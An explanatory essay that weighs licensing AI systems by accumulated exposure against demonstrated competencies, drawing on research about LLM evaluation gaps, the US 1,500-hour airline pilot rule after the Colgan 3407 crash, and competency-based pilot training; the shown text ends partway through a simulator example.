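# Should AI deployment be licensed by accumulated exposure or demonstrated competencies?

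## What a licence certifies and the two kinds of evidence

A **licence** is permission from an authority to do a defined kind of work. The authority can limit it, renew it or withdraw it. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, in a chapter on occupational exams for the OECD, distinguish licences from certificates. A certificate gives its holder a protected title, but people without one may still do the work, whereas nobody may practise a licensed occupation without the licence. Licences are meant to protect the public from unqualified practitioners, so they certify only that the holder has shown the minimum competence for the occupation, often in an exam with no grade above "pass". The holder may also have had to meet conditions on qualifications, experience or health.

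Governments now have to decide whether AI systems should go through something similar. In September 2026 a commission set up by the UK's medicines regulator recommended staged authorisations for new AI models in healthcare, like a learner driver's L-plates. Under the plan, outlined in the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a new model would start work under close supervision and get fuller authorisation only after showing that it performs safely in real use. In earlier minutes, quoted in HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026), the commissioners wanted AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, "to demonstrate capability over time" before taking on riskier work. That could mean passing a series of increasingly hard tests or working for two years without hurting anyone, and different systems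 would qualify under each reading.

On either reading, the authority must predict how a system will behave in work it has not yet done, and all the evidence is about the past.

The prediction applies only within a **scope**, meaning the tasks, places and conditions that the licence covers. (For driving systems, the usual term is "operational design domain".) Alon Bergman, who has proposed licences for clinical AI with two co-authors, gave an example to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A licensed system in a rural clinic might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician. Evidence that would justify letting the system take histories and recommend next steps might be useless for deciding whether it should prescribe on its own.

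Some evidence comes from work already done. **Exposure** is the amount of relevant work, counted in hours, miles, cases or years. An **exposure rule** is a licence condition that requires a set amount of exposure, such as the 1,500 flight hours required of American airline pilots. A **track record** is exposure together with what happened during it, such as crashes per million miles. A track record lets us estimate a **failure rate**, the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure. The **95% upper bound** is the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence.

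Other evidence comes from asking the candidate to perform. A **competency** is an ability needed for the work, described specifically enough for an assessor to judge whether a candidate has shown it. For example, "shuts the intake valve within a minute of a contamination alarm" is specific enough, but "good judgement" is too vague. **Competency-based assessment** means deciding on a licence or promotion by observed performance against stated competencies, however long the candidate took to reach them.

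### What exposure does for people

Hours of experience serve three purposes in a human career, though counting them looks crude beside a good test. First, people learn on the job. A surgeon's five-hundredth operation usually goes better than the fifth, and some of what the surgeon has learned by then is hard to put in a syllabus. Second, some trainees fail a check, lose their nerve or are dismissed over the years, so those who remain are a selected group even if none of them learned anything. Third, colleagues, employers and insurers have time to see how the work turns out and to notice dangerous habits.

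Research on hiring suggests that years of experience predict job performance very weakly. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, pooled 81 samples of workers. Across the 44 samples with data on job performance, covering 11,785 people, the corrected correlation between experience before hiring and later performance was .06, which means experience accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in performance between workers. Paul Sackett and colleagues found a similar figure in 2021. Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a vendor's page that tabulates their results, gives .07 for years of experience, against .33 for work sample tests and .40 for tests of job knowledge. The results for experience vary considerably around the average (the standard deviation is .11, larger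 than the estimate itself), and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* warns against reading only the mean.

These figures should be applied to licensing with care. The workers in the performance samples had all been hired, so the studies cannot show how a complete novice would have done. The studies also measured ordinary job performance, whereas a licence for dangerous work is mostly meant to prevent rare disasters. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also report two exceptions, both from small subsets of studies: experience predicts performance somewhat better when people have only just started a job, and experience of the particular task predicts how well they do in training. Both would make sense if people learn specific things from experience early on and less later. Neither gives much support to a rule that counts only years in a broad occupation.

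One problem with a bare count of exposure is that it doesn't record outcomes. If two crane operators have 4,000 hours each and one has dropped two loads, an exposure rule treats them as equal. The count reflects outcomes only indirectly, because an operator who dropped loads every month would probably have lost the job long before reaching 4,000 hours. A track record includes both the hours and the dropped loads, so an assessor can take both into account.

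Such a record is also more work to keep. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, log every failure (including those that embarrass the employer), and note who else was present. If a supervisor kept reaching over to correct the controls, the operator's clean record is partly due to the supervisor.

### What changes for an AI system

AI systems generally learn little from deployment itself. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and deployment doesn't change them unless the developer updates them. An update raises the separate question of whether the old deployment record still applies. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an opinion piece, contrasts people, who learn continuously from experience, with large language models, which get their capabilities from patterns in text during training. Its claim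 that such models "don't really learn" is too sweeping, because training is a kind of learning, and a system can also improve by keeping notes or retrieving old cases.

Screening also works differently for AI models than for doctors. Junior doctors vary in ability, and the weak ones can leave. Copies of one model, set up the same way, share the same faults, so there are no weaker copies to remove. A developer can screen different versions instead, but if it deploys ten and shows the regulator only the one with a clean log, it has selected partly for luck.

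For a fixed model, then, exposure mainly gives assessors a chance to observe it, and they can gather observations much faster than they could for a person. A person working full time accumulates around 2,000 hours a year, while a thousand copies of a model running continuously accumulate 24,000 hours in a day. Because the copies are the same system, an assessor may pool their hours, which would make no sense for a thousand people. The pooled record is still narrower than it looks. A thousand copies running for one day in June have not operated in winter, and if they all serve similar customers, they may have met the same few situations many thousands of times. Copying also spreads harm, because a fault that would have injured only one practitioner's patients is present in every copy at once.

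So most of the reasons for requiring a set amount of exposure in a human profession would not apply to a fixed model. The one that still applies is that exposure provides a track record.

### From a test to an ability

No exam covers the whole job. Staneva and colleagues describe how American licensing bodies build one. They analyse the occupation, usually by surveying people who work in it, and draw up a test blueprint that sets which skills to examine and how much weight to give each. They then base the tasks on this blueprint. The candidate performs a small sample of the work, and the authority treats a pass as evidence about the rest. This relies on the matching assumption, which is that ability on the tested tasks goes together with ability on the untested ones.

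The assumption holds well enough for people that hardly anyone notices it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). People could in principle misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but they do so in only a few, and consistently. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

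Let H be the set of all the ways people interpret a concept, and let c be the correct one. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions for which c is the only interpretation in H that gives all the correct answers. A person who answers these questions correctly has therefore understood the concept, and the examiner doesn't need to ask more. Let M be the set of ways language models interpret the concept. If every interpretation in M is also in H, the exam works for models too. But if M contains an interpretation that agrees with c on the keystone questions and differs from it elsewhere, a model can pass the exam and still misunderstand the concept in a way no person would.

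To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example. It also got roughly 27% of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so these rates are out of date. The condition on M and H still applies, though, and a higher exam score does not show that it is met.

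More recent evidence is milder. In *FlowBench* (November 2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, but only 71.3% of those that depended on a distance threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89.5% and 80.6%. The threshold questions were harder for both people and models, but people's accuracy fell by about 16 points and the models' by about 9. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. An examiner who judged difficulty by human standards would misjudge how much harder the threshold questions were for the models.

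Examiners also save effort by testing hard cases and assuming competence in the easy ones. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls this a monotonicity expectation, meaning that an agent that succeeds in a difficult scenario should succeed in a comparable easier one. For example, a driver who can merge safely between two close lorries should be able to merge when one of them is gone. Sifakis reports that simulation experiments show AI driving agents do not reliably meet this expectation.

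The people who grant licences bring the same expectation. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe a hypothetical model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Nobody would guess at such a gap, so a user who had seen it do the harder calculus well would give it all their mathematics. A weaker model that could only do arithmetic would make fewer mistakes, because people would give it only arithmetic. From nearly 19,000 survey responses about how one answer changed people's expectations of another, the researchers concluded that when errors are costly, the more capable models of 2024 can do worse on the questions people choose for them. A regulator makes the same kind of choice when deciding what a licence covers.

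To find out whether a test carries over from one group to another, psychologists check for measurement invariance. This means that two candidates of equal ability have the same chances on every question, whichever group they come from. Formally, if X is the set of answers, t the true level of the trait and g the group, the distribution of X given t and g must equal the distribution of X given t alone. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want this established before anyone treats a model's score on a human test as a fact about the model, because without it the score may not measure the trait.

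Sifakis goes further and concludes that an authority needs evidence about what a system knows and how it reasons, since behaviour in a test cannot settle how it will decide in situations nobody foresaw. That may be right for a licence with a very wide scope, but that much evidence is unnecessary for a narrow one. Even on the account in *Potemkin Understanding*, we can expect, without a theory of understanding, that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions will score about 95% on further questions drawn in the same way. A model can also sit thousands of test cases in the time a person needs for one exam, so the examiner can sample the work much more densely and rely less on the matching assumption. Staneva and colleagues similarly advise testing machines on the concrete tasks of the occupation and not crediting them with a general ability that would carry over to different tasks.

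### Two candidates for one licence

Suppose a water company wants an AI system to run a treatment works with no operator in the room. Serious emergencies, such as a chlorine leak or a contaminated intake, happen about once every 10,000 hours. Candidate A has run similar works for 20,000 hours without a failure. Candidate B has run one for only 300 hours, also without a failure, but has correctly handled all of its 200 simulated emergencies of twenty kinds.

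A's record is good evidence about ordinary nights but weak evidence about emergencies. A would be expected to have met about two emergencies, and there is a 13% chance that it met none. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one failure in 6,700 hours, which is higher than the rate at which emergencies arrive, so the record does not rule out that A would fail in every emergency. Unless the log describes events as well as hours, the authority cannot tell which emergencies A has faced or whether an operator stepped in.

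B's test puts the upper bound on failure at about 1.5% per emergency, for emergencies like those in the simulator. It doesn't show whether the simulator behaves like the real works, or how B would handle an emergency outside the twenty kinds tested. B also knew, or could have worked out, that something was about to go wrong, whereas a real leak may begin as one slightly odd reading in the middle of an ordinary night. For ordinary nights, 300 hours without a failure cannot exclude a rate of one failure every 100 hours, or about one every four days.

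B's gap is harder to fill than A's. A could take B's test next week. B could catch up on hours almost as fast, since running another 66 copies for 300 hours each would bring its total to about 20,000 in under two weeks. But those copies would have to run at 66 more waterworks, each with an operator in the room.

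## Flight-hour minimums for airline pilots

The best-known exposure rule is probably the one for American airline pilots. Since 2013, first officers (co-pilots) at US airlines have needed at least 1,500 flight hours, with some exceptions. Congress ordered the rule after a crash in which both pilots had already flown more than 1,500 hours.

### Colgan Air 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, the regional airline Colgan Air was flying a Q400 turboprop from Newark to Buffalo. The crew let the speed fall too far as they slowed to land, and a device called the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn that the wings were about to stall and lose lift because they were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The remedy is to lower the nose and add power. The captain added power but pulled the column back. About 27 seconds later the aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and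 one on the ground.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. It also blamed the crew for failing to watch the airspeed and for chatting during the descent, when the rules forbid it, and blamed Colgan for poor procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. Its list of safety issues includes fatigue, stall training and pilots' training records, but not total flight hours. The pilots had received teamwork training, but their conduct was inconsistent with it, according to the NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022).

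The captain had 3,379 flight hours and the first officer had 2,244. Colgan had hired the captain in 2005 with only 618 hours, so the later rule would have made him fly about 900 more elsewhere first. Colgan had hired the first officer with 1,470 hours, 30 short of the later minimum. The rule might have changed where the captain gained some of his experience, but both pilots would have met it long before the crash.

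Other entries in their files look more worrying. The captain had failed four official flight tests between 1991 and 2007, passing each at a later attempt. When he applied to Colgan, he disclosed only one of his three failures up to then. He had flown the Q400 for just 111 hours. The first officer had spent six of her 1,470 hours before Colgan in actual instrument conditions, such as cloud, where a pilot cannot steer by looking outside. A few minutes before the crash, the cockpit recorder captured her telling the captain that she had flown 1,600 hours around Phoenix, Arizona, and had never seen icing before she joined the airline.

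### The rule and its discounts

Until 2013, a first officer needed only a commercial pilot certificate, which required 250 flight hours, according to AviationPros' *FAA Boosts Aviation Safety with New Pilot Qualification Standards* (2013). ("Certificate" is the Federal Aviation Administration's, or FAA's, term for a licence.) Congress passed the Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act in August 2010, and the FAA published the resulting regulation three years later. The regulation, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), requires a first officer to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade, and a rating for the type of aircraft. To get the full certificate, a pilot must be at least 23 and have 1,500 flight hours.

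The 1,500 hours must include minimum amounts of certain kinds of flying. Perkinson (2026), in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, written for the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, lists 500 hours of cross-country flying, 250 as pilot in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. ISHN's *In wake of plane crash, FAA sets new pilot qualification standards* adds an approved training course and 50 hours in aircraft with more than one engine. The regulation also introduced a second exposure rule, which requires 1,000 hours as an airline co-pilot before a pilot can become an airline captain. The Colgan captain would have met that requirement too, since at most 1,030 of his 2,761 hours at the company were in command, leaving at least 1,731 as co-pilot.

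A restricted certificate lets a pilot with fewer hours work as a first officer but not as a captain. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the conditions for graduates, and AviTrader gives those for everyone else.

| Route to the first officer's seat | Minimum age | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 23 | 1,500 |
| Restricted, without a qualifying degree or military training | 21 | 1,500 |
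| Restricted, two-year aviation degree with at least 30 semester hours of aviation courses | 21 | 1,250 |
| Restricted, four-year aviation degree with 30 to 59 such hours | 21 | 1,250 |
| Restricted, four-year aviation degree with at least 60 such hours | 21 | 1,000 |
| Restricted, military pilot | 21 | 750 |

These discounts imply that an hour of flying has no fixed value. If a graduate with 1,000 hours is as fit for the job as someone else with 1,500, a good course can replace 500 hours of flying. The FAA had already accepted this principle in 2010, when it wrote that "experience is not measured in flight time alone". But a regulator has to judge the quality of the training to set a discount, and a simple hour count was attractive largely because it didn't require that judgement.

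Other countries generally let co-pilots start with fewer hours. International standards also require 1,500 hours for an airline transport licence, but mainly captains need one. A co-pilot can start with either a commercial licence, which requires 200 hours (150 on an approved course), or a multi-crew pilot licence, which is based on assessed competencies. Many airlines use these routes to train cadets from scratch. Todd and Thomas (2013) obtained records from three airlines for *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, a study prepared for Australia's accident investigators. Cadets at these airlines had joined with averages of 246, 278 and 561 hours.

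### How pilots do in airline training

The largest body of evidence on the American rule is the Pilot Source Study, which has compared new pilots' backgrounds with their training results at regional airlines. These airlines fly smaller aircraft, often on behalf of the big carriers, and many pilots start there. *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) examined 9,776 pilots hired by five airlines between 2015 and 2018, and summarised three earlier rounds.

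About 89% of the pilots who were no longer in training at the time of the study had completed it. The figure was 95.7% for pilots with 750 to 999 hours and 94.0% for those with 1,000 to 1,500, so pilots with more than 1,500 hours must have done worse than average. The less experienced groups also needed fewer extra training events (repeated tests or additional lessons). Once pilots were carrying passengers under a check captain's supervision, their total hours made no significant difference to whether they needed extended supervision.

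Pilots who joined with many hours tended to be older and to have been out of college longer, and both were associated with poorer results, so the findings don't show that flying makes pilots worse. Completion was 94.6% among those who had graduated within the previous five years and about 50% among the few who had graduated more than 35 years earlier. Some very experienced applicants may also have been at a regional airline because better-paying carriers had turned them down. Everyone in the 2018 group had to satisfy the rule, so the study doesn't show how people with 300 hours would have done.

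The earlier rounds included pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours, but their results conflict. In the 2010 study, of 2,187 pilots at six airlines, those with 501 to 1,000 hours did best and needed less extra training than those with 500 or fewer. In the 2012 study, of 4,024 pilots at seven other airlines, the 501-to-1,000 group needed more extra training, and those with 1,001 to 1,500 did better. These results don't identify a threshold, if one exists, beyond which pilots are ready.

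The whole series of studies has weaknesses. Pilots reported their own hours, sometimes months before the airline hired them, and the studies measured success in training, not safety in service. The organisation behind the 2018 study also accredits aviation degree programmes, whose graduates did well. Still, pilots who had failed more official flight tests needed more supervised flying on average, which bears directly on the Colgan captain. Failed tests are a kind of track record, and they gave the airlines information that total hours did not.

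### How crews do in the cockpit

Training results are weak evidence of what experienced pilots do better on passenger flights. Todd and Thomas (2012), in *Flight hours and flight crew performance in commercial aviation*, observed crews on 287 ordinary flights. They found no significant difference in technical performance between first officers above and below 1,500 hours, or between more and less experienced captains. But first officers with fewer than 1,500 hours left the autopilot on until a lower altitude, which suggests they flew less of the approach by hand.

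Ordinary flights are a poor place to look for the benefits of experience, because little goes wrong on them. In their 2013 study Todd and Thomas therefore added simulator checks with engine failures and other emergencies, again dividing pilots at 1,500 hours. Every pilot met the required standard in the simulator, but the experienced ones exceeded it more often:

| Airline | Pilots below / above 1,500 hours | Measure | Exceeded the standard, below / above |
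|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 / 404 | Engine failure in cruise | 74% / 88% |
| B | 19 / 150 | Aircraft handling | 16% / 69% |
| C | 26 / 141 | Situation awareness | 36% / 75% |

At Airline B, four of the 19 less experienced pilots had to repeat a landing with an engine out, compared with five of the other 150 pilots.

Todd and Thomas conclude that there was no evidence that low-hour pilots were less competent. That seems too generous, because a check that everyone passes cannot show which pilots are well above the standard, and the experienced pilots did better wherever results differed significantly by hours. However, the examiners may have marked junior pilots down because they were junior. At Airline B, low-hour pilots' marks seemed to be capped at three out of five. The gap also seems to be temporary, since cadets who had been at Airline B for five years and had about 4,000 hours scored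 much like colleagues who had joined from elsewhere and had about 11,000.

Experience probably helps in an emergency, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose 1,500 hours as the dividing line because American law already used it, so their results don't support that threshold in particular.

### Total hours, hours on type and recent hours

A pilot's total flight hours don't distinguish between kinds of exposure. Hours on type are those flown in a particular model of aircraft, and recent hours are those flown in, say, the past 90 days or six months. The Colgan captain had plenty of total hours but few on type, so an assessor would have formed a different impression of him from each figure.

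The crash led senators to ask whether accidents were related to pilots' experience. The Department of Transportation's auditor (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2011) examined 322 accidents on scheduled American passenger flights between 2000 and 2009 and found no direct relationship. First officers in the regional accidents had between 325 and 11,997 total flight hours. But the auditor counted fewer accidents among pilots with more hours in the type of aircraft they were flying, and every captain in the decade's nine other major accidents had more than 1,100 such hours.

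A count of accidents alone cannot give a failure rate. If captains with 2,000 hours on type outnumber those with 12,000 by ten to one, we would expect about ten times as many accidents in the first group even if every captain were equally safe. The auditors acknowledged that they had no comparison group of pilots without accidents.

The letter's figures allow a rough comparison. Regional captains in the accidents averaged 6,408 total flight hours, whereas 356 captains working at two regional airlines in 2009 averaged 12,456. First officers averaged 3,021 and 4,584 hours, respectively. Less experienced pilots may therefore have had more than their share of accidents, but data from two airlines in one year are a weak guide to the whole industry over ten years.

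Studies with better comparisons also favour experience, at levels far above 1,500 hours. In one that Todd and Thomas review, commuter and air-taxi pilots with fewer than 5,000 hours were almost twice as likely to have an accident as those with more, and the benefit levelled off at around 10,000. If that pattern holds for airlines, a pilot with 1,500 hours still has a relatively high risk of an accident. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, has argued that 1,500 is too few. A letter in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Who Has the Time?* (2013) reports his view that people would have died if his first officer had logged much less than 20,000 hours. His view supports experience in general, but no airline could make 20,000 hours a hiring requirement.

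Recent flying may matter more than total hours for some skills. In an experiment on in-flight decisions covered in Todd and Thomas's review, pilots who had flown more in the previous 90 days were more likely to choose the best option, and recent experience predicted the choice better than total experience did. The evidence from airline training is weaker. In the 2018 Pilot Source Study, pilots with more than 497 hours in the previous six months were somewhat more likely to complete their training, but they needed as many extra training events as other pilots, and most pilots had not reported their recent hours. The 1,500-hour minimum applies regardless of when a pilot flew the hours.

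### The safety record

The rule's defenders mostly cite the safety record since. Perkinson counts nearly 1,100 deaths in American airline accidents in the 20 years before the rule, and reports a fatality rate 99.8% lower from 2010 to 2024. Two accidents in 2025 worsened the record, but the improvement is still too large to attribute to luck.

The timing weakens the claim that the rule caused the improvement in safety. Congress passed the Act in 2010, but airlines did not have to comply with the new minimum until August 2013. In the four and a half years between the Colgan accident and that date, airlines could still legally hire first officers with 250 hours, yet no passenger died in a crash of an American airline. Some airlines may have raised their standards early, though.

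Perkinson notes that the same Act that introduced the rule also brought better pilot records, tighter limits on duty time, training in recovering from loss of control, and company-wide systems for managing safety. In November 2013 the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) added compulsory training in stall recovery and in monitoring the flight, both of which had gone wrong in the Colgan cockpit. American airlines went through all these changes within a few years, so their record alone is not enough to separate the effects of each. A fairer test, which Perkinson does not make, would compare them with foreign airlines that made similar improvements but kept hiring cadets.

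The union's president, Jason Ambrosi, makes a better argument when he says the public "doesn't deserve to have on-the-job training in an airliner". New pilots will make mistakes, and it is better that they make them in a small aircraft than in one with 70 passengers. That is a good reason to require some experience beforehand. How much to require depends on how quickly the mistakes stop and whether a simulator could expose those mistakes sooner.

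Families of the Colgan victims pressed Congress for the rule and still defend it. When the Senate considered a new head of the FAA in 2025, Senator Tammy Duckworth argued against any weakening of the rule. *Duckworth Announces Opposition to Bryan Bedford’s Nomination to be FAA Administrator*, published by her office, quotes her pointing to near-misses, a shortage of air traffic controllers and that year's fatal crash. These are reasons to be cautious about any change while the system is under strain, but they don't show that the hours themselves protect passengers.

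### Pilot supply and the dispute up to 2026

Regional airlines have opposed the rule most strongly because they hire most new pilots. Bryan Bedford, then chief executive of Republic Airways, called it "largely inflexible and arbitrary" at a 2014 hearing, according to Plane & Pilot's *Bedford Confirmed to Lead FAA Amid Turmoil*. In 2022 Republic asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy qualify with 750 hours, like military pilots. It argued that its programme exceeded the military standard and would help small towns that were losing flights. The FAA found the academy not comparable to military training and refused, according to AVweb's *FAA Denies Republic Airways 1,500-Hour Exemption Petition*. The agency also thought it "overly simplistic" to expect the change to solve a pilot shortage, Fortune (2022) reported. The union denied there was a shortage and said regional airlines should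 pay more and improve their schedules.

Regional airlines did run short of captains after the pandemic, when the large airlines hired heavily from them. One large carrier told the GAO that it had withdrawn regional service from 29 airports in 2022. The regional airlines could still find first officers with the required hours straight from flight schools, but captains need a further 1,000 hours of airline-type flying. This second exposure rule, which gets far less attention than the first, was the tighter constraint in that episode.

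Later events partly support the union. Average first-year pay for regional first officers rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024, and by 2026 the GAO judged that the supply of pilots was recovering. Flights from the smallest commercial airports had been declining for two decades, partly because of airlines' costs and travellers' willingness to drive to a bigger airport. However, the rule still costs money, because someone has to fund the higher pay that draws people through a longer apprenticeship, and a pilots' union has little reason to object if pilots are scarcer.

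Bedford became head of the FAA in 2025, after declining to promise senators that he would keep the rule. That December he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he supported 1,500 hours together with structured training. SkyWest, another regional airline, won approval for a subsidiary to fly 30-seat jets on scheduled routes under commuter rules, where the minimum does not apply. Perkinson calls this sidestepping. The approval shows that an exposure rule can move low-hour pilots to another part of the industry instead of making them gain experience.

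Congress has since tried to supplement the hour requirements with better training. A 2024 law required the FAA to set up an Enhanced Qualification Program, in which airlines and schools would teach pilots seeking restricted certificates a standard course on automation, airline procedures and specific aircraft. The agency missed its November 2024 deadline and published its guidance, *Enhanced Qualification Program* (2026), on 31 July 2026. The guidance is voluntary, so it cannot change the hour minimums.

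### The cheapest hours

A pilot who leaves flight school with 250 hours may need another 1,250, and aircraft are expensive to hire. Pilots can build those hours by teaching beginners, because instructors log the flight time and are paid for it. Of the pilots in the 2018 study whose work history was known, 42% had worked mainly as flight instructors. Much of that work consists of short flights from a familiar airfield in weather suitable for a learner. A rule that counts hours treats a pilot's thousandth hour over Phoenix the same as the first hour in ice, although the hour over Phoenix is much cheaper to get.

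The evidence on instructing is more favourable than critics suggest. They tend to treat such hours as nearly worthless. The View from the Wing blog post *Trump’s FAA Nominee Challenged The 1,500 Hour Rule for Pilots* contrasts academy training with the "random flight hours" that pilots collect to qualify. Smith and colleagues found that instructors did slightly better than others in airline training in 2010 and 2018, though not in 2012. Most of the experienced pilots at Todd and Thomas's Airline A had come from small aircraft or similar work, but they outscored the cadets. However, they had joined with an average of about 3,800 hours, so their results don't show what the first 1,500 are worth.

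The wait can also leave pilots less prepared. Smith, Smith and Bjerke (2017), in *Pilot Source Study 2015*, compared pilots hired before and after the law and concluded that the compulsory gap between earning certificates and starting airline training had weakened the benefits of a good education and relevant experience. Someone who learns to fly in a disciplined crew and then spends two years teaching beginners may forget some of what they learned.

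A company that had to log 100,000 hours before its AI system could work unsupervised would have the same incentive. It would do best to run copies of the system at the easiest sites on the quietest nights.

Regulators can respond by requiring particular kinds of hours, as the FAA does with night and instrument flying. This works only if the categories cover the right difficulties. Instrument time counts towards the American minimum whether the pilot is in real cloud or wearing a hood that blocks the view outside. Before she joined Colgan, the first officer had six hours of actual instrument time and 86 hours of simulated, so she would probably have met the 75-hour requirement without ever having seen ice on a wing. The FAA could add minimums for icing, stalls and engine failures, but many of these events are too rare or too dangerous to seek out in flight. A pilot can practise them in a simulator,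 where an examiner can also see whether the response was right.

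## Competency-based training and checking of pilots

Airline pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers for recurrent training, where they practise emergencies and show that they can still handle them. National rules traditionally set a fixed list of manoeuvres for these sessions. **Evidence-based training** instead uses the sessions to assess and develop a small number of broad competencies.

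### The fixed list

The traditional rules for pilot training were based largely on losses of early jets, according to the *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. Regulators assumed that pilots who had repeated an event in training would cope with it in service. They added new events as new kinds of accident occurred, until the sessions were full and the training became a box-ticking exercise.

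Meanwhile aircraft had become much more reliable, and many accidents, including the Colgan crash, happened to aircraft that were working normally. In a "controlled flight into terrain", the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground, almost always partly because they have misjudged their situation. Rehearsing another engine failure does little to prevent accidents like these.

### Redesigning the sessions

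In 2007 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, began a review of pilot training with regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. The group drew on several kinds of data, each with a different weakness.

| Source | Amount | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers in the cockpit on normal flights | About 10,000 flights | Threats and errors, and how crews dealt with them | Little, but it takes a lot of staff |
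| Flight recorders | Over 3 million flights | How often defined events occur, such as unstable approaches | Why they occurred, and errors such as flying at the wrong altitude |
| American accident and incident records, 1962–2010 | Over 3,000 events | Which competencies were lacking | Crews who met the same problem and coped |
| Training results from airlines with advanced programmes | Three years | Which skills pilots find hard or lose | Whether those skills matter in service |

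Pilots' training needs differed between manoeuvres and between generations of aircraft, so ICAO divides airliners into six categories, from the Boeing 707 to the latest jets, and gives each its own training programme. Most of the data are a track record of the whole industry, which the group used to decide what to test in each pilot.

To choose the events, experienced pilots scored every threat and error they could identify on three five-point scales. Likelihood (L) runs from once in a career or less to more than once a year. Severity (S) is the most likely outcome for a pilot with no training in the event, from negligible to catastrophic. Benefit (B) runs from training that makes no difference to training that is essential. In outline, the group kept an event if it met any of these conditions:

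- L × S × B was above the median for that generation of aircraft, and B was at least 3.
- L × S was above the median.
- B was at least 4.

The last condition keeps rare disasters from being overlooked. A catastrophe that a pilot meets once in a career scores 1 × 5 on the first two scales, the same as a trivial nuisance that comes up every month. The scores are also only rankings, which are good enough for sorting events into a syllabus but are not estimates of risk. An event that happens every year is perhaps 35 times as common as one that happens once in a career, but it scores no more than five times as high.

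ICAO also concluded that no list would be complete, because the next accident "may be something completely unexpected". The new programme therefore uses events mainly to let pilots show competencies they would need in any emergency.

### Inside a module

IATA's *Competency-Based Training and Assessment (CBTA) Expansion within the Aviation System* lists nine pilot competencies. Three are mostly technical: applying procedures, controlling the flight path through automation, and controlling it by hand. Five were formerly called non-technical skills: communication, leadership and teamwork, problem solving and decision making, situation awareness, and workload management. The ninth, applying knowledge, was added later. When Straume (2025) reported on the work of ICAO's licensing panel to the air traffic controllers' federation in *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*,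 the panel had not yet discussed adding this competency to its own lists.

Each competency comes with behaviours that an instructor can see or hear. For workload management, the instructor can watch whether a pilot shares out tasks, asks for more time, or goes back to finish a checklist after an interruption.

ICAO's model programme gives each pilot 48 hours in the simulator over three years, divided into modules. A module normally opens with an evaluation, in which the crew fly a realistic trip where something goes wrong. The instructor plays the air traffic controller and the cabin crew, takes notes, and normally gives no help. In the manoeuvres phase that follows, the pilots practise difficult flying tasks, with coaching from the instructor, until they reach a set standard. The longest phase consists of further realistic flights. The instructor adapts these to the weaknesses seen in the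 evaluation and can interrupt them to teach.

A pilot cannot practise every possible malfunction in 48 hours. ICAO therefore groups malfunctions by what they demand of the crew, such as immediate action, a complex procedure, or flying with damaged controls or unreliable instruments. A pilot who handles one malfunction well gets credit for the others in its group. This saves much simulator time, but it assumes that a pilot who can handle one malfunction in a group can handle the rest.

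ICAO left the grading scale to airlines, which may use anything from "acceptable/unacceptable" to a graduated scale. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*, instructors grade each competency at the end of the module, using standard descriptions known as word pictures. An instructor who had no chance to judge a competency may record "not observed". On a typical five-point scale, 1 means the pilot's performance led to an unsafe situation, 2 is the minimum acceptable, 3 is adequate and 5 is exemplary.

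An instructor who grades a pilot below standard must link the grade to observed behaviour that could reduce safety margins unacceptably, and then concentrate the remaining training on the cause. If the pilot is still below standard in any competency at the end of the training, ICAO wants the airline to stop the pilot from flying passengers until the pilot has had further training and another assessment shows that the problem is gone.

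### One captain's module

Suppose a crew are descending towards a busy airport when the controller changes their runway. A minute later a hydraulic system fails. The captain, who is flying, also starts reprogramming the flight computer, telling the first officer which checklist to read and correcting how it is read. Nobody watches the speed. The aircraft is 25 knots too fast when it passes 1,000 feet. The airline's rules require the crew to abandon the landing at that point, but the captain continues to 400 feet before doing so.

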